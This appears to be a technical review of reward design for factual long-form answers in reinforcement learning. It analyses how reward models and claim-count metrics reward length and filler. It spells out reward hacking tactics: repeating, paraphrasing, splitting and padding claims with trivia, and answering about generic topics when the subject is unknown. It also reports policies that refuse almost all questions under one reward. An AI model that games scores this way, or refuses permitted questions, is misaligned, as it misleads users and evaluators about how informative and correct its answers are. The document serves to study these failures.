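DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. It seemed accurate when the correct solution was much longer, but only because it favoured long solutions. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and these models chose wrong answers more often when the correct one was wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy dropped by 25 points, to little better than chance. The rewriting may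 also have made some solutions worse in ways other than length, so verbosity may not explain the whole drop.

On RewardBench2, however, the same four models tended to give longer responses higher rewards. A reward model can evidently penalise length in arithmetic and reward it elsewhere, so it is hard to show with a single test that a model is free of length bias.

The RewardBench2 correlations mix responses to many different prompts, and a prompt that needs a long answer may also get good answers. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more. Fein and colleagues measured that correlation with 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the Qwen3 experiments, it was only 0.134.

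A preference that weak may still be enough to double the length of answers. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even slight differences in reward matter, and their effect can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Li and colleagues saw length rise throughout training, which fits this explanation. The explanation remains a conjecture because the 64 responses didn't come from the Qwen3 policies, whose answers may have shown a stronger correlation.

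### When longer answers are better

Hard questions often need longer answers. In the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, where an exact check of the final answer replaced the reward model, a policy trained with standard GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME24, a difficult competition, and 87.2% on MATH500, an easier set. A policy whose training cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens scored 32.5% on AIME24 and 86.5% on MATH500, so the limit lowered the score by 8.5 points on the hard problems but only 0.7 points on the easier ones. Any fixed length target would have the same problem, because a target long enough for the hard questions encourages padding on the easy ones.

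Even on the hard problems, the policy produced more text than it needed. Standard GRPO used an average of 12,885 tokens on AIME24, while the length-adjusted reward reached 44.0% with 8,760. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model, standard GRPO lengthened the MATH500 responses from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, but the score stayed at 92.1%. Most of this text is reasoning before the final answer. It can help a model get the answer right, but its length is a poor measure of how much a reader learns from the answer.

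Research on selecting training examples gives a stronger argument for length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned models on only the longest examples in existing datasets. A Mistral-7B model trained on all of OpenHermes-2.5, about a million examples, scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, where a model judge grades answers out of 10. Models trained on 1,000 of the longest examples scored 6.83 or 6.97, depending on how the researchers sampled them. So a thousandth of the data, picked largely by length, gave most of the performance. But the judge may have been biased toward long answers, and 1,000 examples picked another way might also have done well, so these scores don't show how much length itself contributed.

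Length can work as a filter for data and still fail as a reward because sorting existing examples by length doesn't make them longer. Their writers, human or machine, weren't rewarded for length, so a long example is usually long because the task required it. A policy in training, however, writes new answers after every update, and if the reward favors length, the next answers can be longer than any in the original data.

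The filter also compares answers to different questions. The longest examples in a large collection probably include many demanding requests, such as detailed explanations and multi-step problems, and a model can learn a lot from those. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so selecting for length can only favour wordier answers. Results from Singhal and colleagues suggest that this helps little. Choosing the longest of a model's eight answers to each question gave a statistically significant improvement on only one of their three datasets.

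A filter would lose its advantage if a designer applied it repeatedly to the policy's own output. Suppose the designer samples answers, keeps the longest, fine-tunes the policy on them and repeats this with the new policy. Each round makes wordy answers more probable in the next, so the filter has the same effect as a length reward.

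## How can a model raise its claim count without saying more?

An extractor model splits a response into claims, and the claim count is the number it lists. This count ignores greetings and connecting phrases, so it avoids some of the padding that a length reward encourages. But two claims can contain the same information, and some contain almost none, so a policy can raise the count without telling the reader anything more about the question.

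### Five ways to inflate the count

The passage "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. Wind set its deck twisting." contains two claims. Each change below raises the count. All counts come from splitting the text by hand.

| Method | Change to the passage | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Add "The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940." | 2 → 3 |
| Paraphrase | Add "The structure came down on the seventh of November in 1940." | 2 → 3 |
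| Splitting | Replace the first sentence with "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. The month was November. The day was the 7th." | 2 → 4 |
| Triviality | Add "The bridge was a structure. It existed before it collapsed." | 2 → 4 |
| Listing | Add "Other suspension bridges include the Golden Gate, the George Washington and the Verrazzano-Narrows." | 2 → 5 |

Together, the five changes bring the passage to 11 claims, as many as in the long, complete answer about the bridge. The reader still learns nothing more about when or why the bridge fell. A fact-checker wouldn't object, because every added sentence is true.

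Comparing strings could catch the repeated sentence but not the paraphrase. Extractors usually process a response one sentence at a time and combine the lists of claims, without checking for claims that appeared in earlier sentences. Small models also repeat themselves without any incentive. Amatya and colleagues examined long answers from Gemma-2b before factuality training and found that a third repeated some sentence at least three times.

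### Easy claims also raise precision

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and five are supported, so its precision is 50%. Adding ten safe claims raises precision to 75% (15 of 20), although the five errors are still there. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden writes "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision.

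They also showed that models can easily learn to write this way. They wrote a few biographies by hand, some full of trivial statements and others full of repetition, and used Mistral-7B to produce more in each style. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to answer ordinary prompts in the two styles. The table gives factual precision before and after they applied their remedy, a filter called Core.

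| Subject | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% | 82.2% → 0.7% | 35.4% → 5.4% |
| Culture | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% | 87.1% → 3.4% | 72.7% → 1.0% |
| Geography | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% | 75.8% → 1.7% | 80.7% → 1.2% |
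| Medicine | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% | 49.5% → 0.0% | 39.5% → 0.1% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 82.2% on biographies by stating the obvious, well above the 54.0% that Mistral scored with ordinary answers. Repetition helped GPT-2 less on biographies, perhaps because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

These models learned to pad from examples that the researchers wrote. The experiment therefore shows that the score is easy to inflate, but not that a policy would learn to pad on its own during reinforcement learning.

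### How Core filters claims

Core works between extraction and verification, and it can use the output of any extractor.

1. A model trained to recognise entailment compares the claims in pairs. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Core may keep only one claim from such a pair, so it drops exact repeats and most paraphrases.
2. The user, or a language model, writes a list of generic claims that hold for almost anything in the domain. For biographies these include "is a person", "exists" and "breathes".
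3. Each extracted claim c receives a weight of −log P(c | h), where h is whichever generic claim makes c most probable. If being a person makes a claim 99% probable, its weight is about 0.01 in natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.1%, the weight is about 6.9.
4. An optimiser selects the compatible set of claims with the largest total weight. It also checks that the sentences in the response really make the claims attributed to them. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues excluded any claim that a generic claim already entails.

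The weights also protect against a model that hedges by listing every possibility. A response containing the claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails is sure to get one right, for a precision of 50%. If the extractor also lists the combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects it over the two separate claims because its probability is far lower than it would be if they were independent. The combined claim is false, so precision falls to zero.

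The table shows that Core removed the advantage of trivial and repetitive text in all four subjects, but precision on ordinary medical answers also fell by 12 points. Jiang and colleagues tested Core on text written to exploit the unfiltered score, and training a policy against Core might expose other weaknesses.

In the bridge passage, Core should remove the repetition, the paraphrase and probably the trivial statements. But it would keep all three parts of the split date, because the year does not entail the month or the day, and no single sentence states the whole date. It would also keep the names of the other bridges, which are neither duplicates nor obvious.

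Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, a study of how context affects fact-checking, applied Core to ordinary biographies from 12 language models. The average number of claims fell from 43.5 to 24.0, while precision barely changed, from 33.0% to 32.3%. In these biographies, redundancy distorted the count far more than it distorted precision. Core missed some of the redundancy, and one biography of Dr. Dre still had several versions of the claim that he was a rapper.

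### Informative does not mean relevant

Core weights a claim by how surprising it is to someone who knows only generic facts about the subject, not by whether it helps answer the question. General knowledge of bridges wouldn't lead a reader to expect that a cocker spaniel named Tubby died in the collapse, so that claim gets a high weight whether the reader asked about animals or engineering.

Core would probably keep nearly all 12 claims in the padded bridge answer because they are distinct and specific. The padded answer would then still outrank the short, complete one.

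Jiang and colleagues describe an optional addition to Core that takes the question into account. A model judges whether the sentence behind each claim is relevant, and Core multiplies the claim's weight by 1 if it is and by 0 if it is not. This depends on the model judging relevance correctly.

### The count depends on the extractor

A sentence has no natural number of claims, so the count depends on the extraction method. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on the same biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people each. The coarsest method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography, FActScore's extracted 32.6, and the finest extracted 43.5.

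One sentence in their comparison describes the mathematician John Nash's early aptitude and the two degrees he earned in 1948. A language model split it into four, five or nine claims, depending on the method, and the researchers split it into 12 by hand. FActScore's nine included separate claims for Nash's bachelor's degree in mathematics and his master's degree, and another for both together. It then added the university to the combined claim, and later the year, and counted the longer versions as new claims. The extractor was repeating and splitting facts that the sentence stated once.

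Extractors can also produce claims that the source text doesn't make. A method based on grammatical parsing turned the Nash sentence into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". On average across the 12 models, 14% of that method's claims had no support in the sentences they came from, compared with 4% for the method that split text most finely.

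Wanner and colleagues prefer fine splits because they make it easier to locate an error within a sentence. This is sensible for checking facts. Across the five methods that prompted a language model, the claim count more than doubled, but precision changed little, ranging from 33.0% to 35.3%. An extractor can therefore be good enough for measuring precision but still give an arbitrary count.

Using one extractor throughout training does not cancel out inflated claim counts, because extractors do not inflate all text equally. If an extractor doubled the count of every response, standard GRPO would produce the same advantages, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. But FActScore's extractor found more claims in biographies by Vicuna-13B than in those by Vicuna-7B (45.8 against 43.9), while the most fine-grained method found fewer (57.3 against 59.8). During training, a policy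 could raise its reward by learning which phrasings its extractor splits most.

The October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues found similar faults in VeriScore, which many researchers use to evaluate factuality training.

- In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", as claims and labelled them supported. A title on its own asserts nothing.
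- In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims. They differ only by a grammatical mistake.
- Two people independently labelled 300 extracted claims, and both judged 24 of them not to be claims at all. The researchers had balanced the sample across VeriScore's labels, so 8% is not an estimate of the overall rate.

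When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, the claim lists from the two runs were identical for fewer than half of them. Lists can differ in wording but have the same length, so this result doesn't show how much the counts varied. But even a difference of one or two claims could matter in GRPO, because when four responses contain about the same number of claims, random variation in the extractor may determine which of them training reinforces.

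### F1@K and its arbitrary target

VeriScore's F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, limits how much a response can gain from a high claim count. Recall reaches 1 once a response has K supported claims, regardless of their content. With K set to 20, a response that states in 20 different ways that Biden is human has perfect precision, full recall and an F1@K of 1, as long as the extractor treats the statements as separate claims. A response that answers the question completely in ten correct claims has a recall of 0.5 and scores only 0.67. Recall usually means the share of required items that were found, but F1@K has no list of required items.

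The formula also encourages guessing. If a response has T claims and S of them are supported, with S below K, F1@K simplifies to

2S/(T + K).

Adding a claim raises the expected value of this expression if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. The response with ten correct claims scores 0.67, so if the reward were F1@K, adding any claim with a better than one-in-three chance of passing the check would raise the expected reward. A trivial claim almost always passes, so adding one is a safer way to raise the reward than adding a difficult explanation.

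Recall stops rising at K, but padding can still raise the score. A response with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.89 when K is 20. Adding ten safe claims would raise its precision from 80% to 86% and its score to 0.92, without correcting any of the five errors.

K is normally the median claim count of the models under comparison, so it depends on which models the evaluator includes. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same set of biographies using values of K from different groups of models. They trained the second model in the table on a reduced version of Chen and colleagues' reward. FAITH is the model that answers in a word or two.

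| Models used to set K | K | Untrained Llama | Reduced Chen reward | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score changed by 0.111 even though its biographies stayed the same. The gap between it and the second model never exceeded about 0.03 in these three rows. The order of the models did not change, so F1@K can still rank models within a single comparison, but scores from papers that use different values of K are not comparable. K can also affect whether a result seems real. In their main evaluation, Amatya and colleagues found one statistically significant gain for a model trained on the full Chen reward, and it disappeared when they raised K from 20 to 23.

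FactAlign, another of the methods they reproduced, uses F1@100 in training. It labels a response as desirable if it scores above the model's average. Most answers contain far fewer claims than the target of 100, so nearly every additional supported claim raises the score. However, the version its developers released did not make more claims than the original Llama model. The average number of claims fell from 46.0 to 45.2, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%.

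The result was worse when Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2b with the same method but without the general-purpose data that FactAlign had mixed in. The answers became shorter and less repetitive, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. A high target for the claim count therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, though answers can improve under one.

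### Rewarding the policy for matching its old claim count

A designer can avoid a single K by setting a separate target for each prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2025, after their policies had learned to give short, uninformative answers. They divided the number of claims in the new response by the number in the untrained model's response to the same prompt, and capped the score at 1. If the untrained model had written 22 claims, a policy that wrote 11 would score 0.5, and one that wrote more than 22 would gain nothing from the extra claims.

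The reward made answers longer, mainly late in training. It also produced lower accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks than the other two approaches tested, the original penalty for thin content and a win-rate reward.

The targets may explain part of this loss. On biographies, the untrained Qwen3-4B made about 17 claims per answer, and fewer than five were correct. A policy that knows only five facts for such a prompt must guess or pad to add the 12 or so claims it still needs for the full reward. Some of the loss may also come from Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing accuracy measure, which longer answers are less likely to pass even if each claim is just as reliable.

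For the win-rate reward, a judge model compared the new response with the untrained model's response. The policy earned a reward of 1 only if the judge preferred its response for information density, and the judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. This reward barely changed the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's longer answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge was not ignoring accuracy, and the policy could win without adding detail.

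Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on whether an application needs accuracy or detail more. They compared the number and accuracy of claims, so their results don't show whether the extra claims under the ratio reward helped answer the questions.

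## Does counting only supported claims measure useful detail?

Chen and colleagues prefer the detail level, or number of supported claims, to length as a measure of detail because it excludes invented facts. However, it counts true claims that do not address the question, called filler, the same as required facts. Filler also usually passes the verifier more easily than required facts do.

### The three-part factuality reward

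Chen and colleagues released their reward in August 2025, revised the paper in July 2026 and presented the work at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. If a response contains T claims and F of them are supported, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

- F/(T + 1) is factual precision with one added to the denominator.
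- λ log(1 + F) rewards the detail level. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim is worth less than the one before. With natural logarithms, the first adds 0.69λ and the thirty-first adds 0.03λ. The term has no upper limit.
- The last term rewards relevance and general quality. The judge is the untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two is better. Chen and colleagues instructed it to ignore length and not to check facts.

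A response that doesn't follow the required format, which is a passage of reasoning followed by an answer, receives −1 instead.

The weights λ and μ control the last two terms. In the experiments, μ was 0 or 0.1 and λ was 0, 0.01 or 0.1. The precision term can range from 0 to nearly 1, while the judge's approval adds at most 0.1.

### When an extra claim raises the reward

Suppose the policy adds one claim to a response, and that claim has probability q of being supported. The expected precision term changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2). The new value is higher when

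(F + q)(T + 1) > F(T + 2),

which simplifies to

q > F/(T + 1).

Adding a claim raises the expected precision term exactly when the claim's chance of passing the check exceeds the term's current value. Because that value is always below 1, a claim that is certain to pass always raises the term, while a fact central to the question raises it only if the policy is likely enough to get the fact right.

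A response with 12 supported claims out of 27 has a precision term of 12/28, or 0.429. These counts are close to the average that Amatya and colleagues measured for biographies written by the untrained Llama model. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Added claim | Chance of being supported | Expected precision term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic filler | 100% | 0.448 | +0.020 |
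| Central fact the policy knows well | 80% | 0.441 | +0.013 |
| Central fact it half remembers | 40% | 0.428 | −0.001 |
| Central fact it can only guess | 20% | 0.421 | −0.008 |

Adding ten claims of generic filler would raise the precision term from 0.43 to 0.58 (22/38). That gain of 0.15 is larger than the whole relevance bonus of 0.1, so the policy would earn a higher reward even if the judge withheld the bonus because of the filler. Six such claims would be enough to make up for the lost bonus.

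Filler also weakens the incentive to attempt facts that are hard to get right. A central fact with a 50% chance of passing would have raised the expected precision term before the padding, but would lower it after ten filler claims, because a claim then needs a better than 58% chance of passing to raise it.

The detail term partly offsets this effect because it never falls when the policy adds a claim, so slightly riskier claims become worth including. In the example with 12 supported claims, a new claim needs a 42% chance of being supported when λ is 0.01, down from 43% without the term, and a 35% chance when λ is 0.1. This is the best argument for the detail term, because an answer sometimes needs facts that the policy isn't sure of. But the term also rewards filler, and does so more often.

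Because q is the chance of passing the check, it also depends on the verifier's mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators audit 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, and judged that the evidence supported the other rejected claims.

The detail level also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the untrained model's biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5.

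### Filler on subjects the policy doesn't know

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, when they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were not readily available. It then offered information on immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it.

The precision term explains why training would reinforce such an answer. If the statement that Wildes is an immigration attorney counts as one supported claim, it scores 1/2 on its own. Adding 20 correct facts about immigration law raises the score to 21/22, or about 0.95. An admission that the policy doesn't know who Wildes is contains no claims and scores 0.

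Chen and colleagues also imagined a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Reciting an article with 50 supported claims would earn 0.98 for precision and, with λ at 0.01, another 0.04 for detail. An answer to the question with 12 of its 27 claims supported would earn 0.55 in total, even with the full relevance bonus.

The relevance bonus deters padding more effectively on subjects where the policy can make many supported claims. If an answer already has 30 supported claims and no errors, adding ten filler claims raises its precision term by less than 0.01, while losing the judge's approval lowers the reward by 0.1. The incentive to pad should therefore be strongest on subjects where the policy can make few supported claims.

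### What happened when Chen and colleagues varied the terms

Chen and colleagues trained policies with different combinations of the three reward terms to measure what each term contributed. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
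|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

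Adding the detail term to the precision reward raised precision from 69.7% to 74.5% and supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3. The resulting policy had the highest precision of the six but the lowest win rate, at 36.9%.

Chen and colleagues found the rise in precision counterintuitive, since one might expect a reward for making more claims to make a policy less careful. Both scores can rise together because, by the inequality above, a filler claim that is almost certain to pass increases both F and F/(T + 1).

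The claim counts support this explanation. The policy with the detail term made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the precision-only policy, but only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the net addition was supported, compared with roughly half of the untrained model's claims. If the policy had been adding difficult facts that it previously left out, more of them would probably have been unsupported. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found additional general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question, though they did not report how many.

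The inequality doesn't explain why the effect was so large. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.01, the detail term adds only 0.006 for ten filler claims, compared with 0.15 from the precision term. Chen and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward remained small.

The precision term may already have favoured filler, and the detail term may only have helped the policy find it. The policy trained with the detail term reached higher precision than the one trained on precision alone, so the precision-only policy had apparently not found the answers that score best under its own reward. Chance may also have contributed, because Chen and colleagues report only one result per setting and no error bars.

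Chen and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model with a win rate of 51.0%. Even without the detail term, training on the precision reward lowered the win rate to 43.5%.

A win rate is indirect evidence of filler because the judge compares whole answers. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy by direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This policy made only 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was 37.8%, almost as low as that of the policy with the detail term. An answer can therefore lose for reasons other than extra claims. On the other hand, model judges often favour longer answers, yet the policy with 38.3 supported claims lost most often. If GPT-4o shared that preference, the win rate may understate how much the answers had deteriorated.

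### How far the relevance term corrects the problem

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that policies exploit the precision and detail terms, and they use the relevance term to counter this. The policy trained with the relevance term but without the detail term had a precision of 68.1%, made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model, and had a win rate of 54.4%. They chose this policy as their main model, even though its reward gives no separate weight to detail. The precision term still encourages additional safe claims.

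Restoring the detail term at λ = 0.01 gave 13% more supported claims than the main model, but lowered precision by one point and win rate by 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues consider both settings reasonable. They recommend the main model to designers who want accurate, directly relevant answers, and the version with the detail term to those who want more detail and can accept some related information that the question did not ask for.

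At λ = 0.1, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had returned, though less severely than under precision alone, where the win rate was 43.5%. They take this difference as evidence that the relevance term was still helping.

The relevance term may also have changed which claims the policy added. With it, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, so about two-thirds of the added claims were supported, compared with about 95% without it. Specific facts about a subject are easier to get wrong than general background, so the lower share would fit a policy that was adding more of what the question asked for. It could also mean that the policy became less accurate.

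Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, one from the main model and one from the untrained model, show both the benefits of training and the padding that remains. The untrained model listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The main model left out many such inventions and added facts that the untrained model had omitted, including the hospital's address and its role in the history of insulin coma therapy. But it also gave both the address and the founding year twice, and ended with general remarks about how the hospital serves its community. The extractor may list another supported claim each time a fact is repeated.

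Results on individual benchmarks suggest that filler remained a problem on hard questions. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, the main policy's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 84 times as many parameters, scored 22.3% precision with 10.9 supported claims per answer on the same prompts. The small policy is unlikely to contain more knowledge of these subjects than DeepSeek-V3. Leaving out uncertain claims could explain its higher precision, but not its larger number of supported claims.

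Some of those claims may be relevant facts that the model knew but hadn't mentioned before, as in the Bellevue answer, while others are probably easier statements. The win rate on Factory-Hard was 47.1%, the lowest of the six benchmarks. On LongFact, where the number of supported claims hardly changed, it was 65.2%. Biographies don't fit this pattern, because supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8 and the policy still won 59.8% of the comparisons.

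Chen and colleagues used different models for verification in training and in testing to guard against one form of overfitting. They did not have people check the answers because of the cost. They also did not measure coverage, so the 54.4% win rate shows that GPT-4o slightly preferred the answers overall, but not whether they contained more of what each question required.

### Filler in an independent test

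In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a test of the same reward on the same Llama model. They used a language model to label each supported claim in its biographies as either relevant to the question or filler. Biographies with more filler received higher rewards on average. Under the formula, adding filler always raises the reward if the rest of the answer stays the same. The biographies with more filler may also have contained more errors, but not enough to cancel this gain.

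Some biographies earned high scores without describing the right person. The examples below come from a run without the relevance term. A judge did not prefer any of them to the reference answer, so under the full reward each would have missed only a 0.1 bonus.

| Person in the question | Main subject of the answer | Precision term |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
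| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Other Japanese artists and their period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

The average biography from that run had 10.5 supported claims out of 25.6, which would give a precision term of about 0.39. The Diego Suarez answer scored more than twice that by stating, for example, that garden designers consider soil type. Like the Leon Wildes answer, it disclaimed specific knowledge of the person and then gave generic facts about their profession.

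After training with the full reward, 36% of the policy's biographies contained filler. This isn't strong evidence of reward hacking, because the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to about 46%. Amatya and colleagues also recalculated the scores without irrelevant claims, which allows a comparison with the model before training. Alpaca-Fact is a set of fact-seeking instructions on varied subjects.

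| Model | Benchmark | Supported claims, before → after filtering | Factual precision, before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | Biography | 12.0 → 10.6 | 35.1% → 28.3% |
| Three-part reward | Biography | 10.1 → 9.0 | 34.2% → 30.1% |
| Untrained Llama | Alpaca-Fact | 19.9 → 15.9 | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| Three-part reward | Alpaca-Fact | 17.6 → 13.2 | 62.4% → 47.1% |

Filtering out claims labeled irrelevant lowered the trained policy's precision less than the untrained model's on biographies, but more on Alpaca-Fact (15 points compared with 13). These results don't consistently show that training increased filler. The automatic labels also caused some relevant claims to be removed, so there is probably less filler than these drops suggest.

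The short training run may explain why the policy changed so little. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas Chen and colleagues trained all the model's weights. In the first of their two runs, Amatya and colleagues found that the average reward rose by only 0.014 between the first 80 steps and the last 80, while the rewards of individual batches fluctuated by as much as 0.9. They trained every other method only once on the shared model. They repeated this one to include the relevance term and got much the same results.

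Their policy had therefore learned very little from the reward, and its filler probably came mostly from the original model and the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the formula gives high scores to irrelevant answers a model already produces, but not that a policy learns to produce more of them. The evidence for that comes from the ablation by Chen and colleagues, in which longer training on precision and detail was followed by more supported claims and a lower win rate.

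### Comparisons with other rewards

Amatya and colleagues examined five rewards, including the three-part one, and found related faults in the other four. KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If a policy has probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more when p is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions, but in a run that followed the published procedure more closely, it refused only about 0.2%.

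Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's long and short answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME trains on preferences for factual precision, but its reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. The three-part reward gave its own policy the highest scores, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required reasoning format and received −1. The researchers conclude that these rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance, and that the choice of reward matters more than the choice of training algorithm. Their short training runs limit the second conclusion because the algorithms had little opportunity to produce different results.

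The three-part reward raised factual scores more in *Only Say What You Know*, where the average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B. The smaller Qwen models did slightly worse, with Qwen3-8B falling from 65.6 to 65.2 and Qwen3-4B from 60.6 to 59.9. The gain for Llama suggests that the flat results of Amatya and colleagues were due at least partly to their short training. But F1@K counts filler just as the reward does, so it can't show whether the answers became more useful.

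Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) looked for that kind of damage in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3 models with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, following Chen and colleagues at Meta, and compared it with a binary reward. The binary reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding filler to an error-free answer can't raise the binary reward, and every additional claim risks reducing it to 0.

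The VeriScore reward lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 76.2% to 51.7%, while the binary reward lowered it to 45.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests the general quality of answers, the VeriScore-trained model's score fell by 22.8% and the binary-trained model's by 1.4%. The binary reward also left the number of correct claims almost unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward had roughly halved the length of answers.

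The verifier penalised contradictions but not claims that lacked evidence, and a penalty discouraged the policy from drifting far from the original model. Both features may have helped to preserve detail. The lower AlpacaEval score under the VeriScore reward is consistent with padding, but AlpacaEval does not identify which claims were irrelevant. Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that style changes and verification errors can also distort a continuous reward.

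## Does a judge's preference for one answer over another measure informativeness?

A pairwise relevance judgement partly measures informativeness, because the judge reads the question and can prefer the answer that addresses it. Adding a true but irrelevant fact always raises a claim count, but it may not help the answer win a comparison. However, the judge returns only one verdict on the whole answer, which does not identify what information is missing, and an answer can win for its tone, layout or length.

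### One verdict for the whole answer

Suppose a judge compares each of four answers about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse with a reference answer that gives the date and names "high wind" as the cause. The three required points are again the date, the self-reinforcing twisting and the deck's flexibility. An answer that beats the reference gets a bonus of 0.1, the weight used in the experiments below. The answers and verdicts are invented.

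| Answer | Required points | Filler claims | Verdict | Bonus | Advantage from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 0 | Win | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| Complete but padded | 3 | 10 | Win | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| Incomplete | 2 | 0 | Win | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| Date only | 1 | 0 | Loss | 0 | −0.075 |

The bonus correctly discourages the answer that gives only the date. However, it treats the other three answers alike, so it doesn't reward the policy for adding the missing point or removing the filler. Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection, noting that a holistic preference does not identify which question-specific content is missing.

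GRPO also applies a response's advantage to every token in it. If the padded answer wins because it explains the twisting, training makes the filler more likely along with the explanation. Any reward that gives each response a single number has this problem. A finer score can correct it over many comparisons, because it gives different scores to answers that differ only in their filler, while a win-or-lose verdict often scores them the same.

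### When the verdict stops teaching

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a bonus for winning has no effect when all the responses win or all of them lose. If k of n responses win and the bonus is μ, it changes each winner's advantage by μ(1 − k/n) and each loser's by −μk/n.

If each of the n responses in a group independently has probability p of winning, they all win or all lose with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. Chen and colleagues used groups of four responses, and Wang and colleagues used groups of eight.

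| Chance that a response wins | Groups of four with no signal | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 21% | 4% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% |

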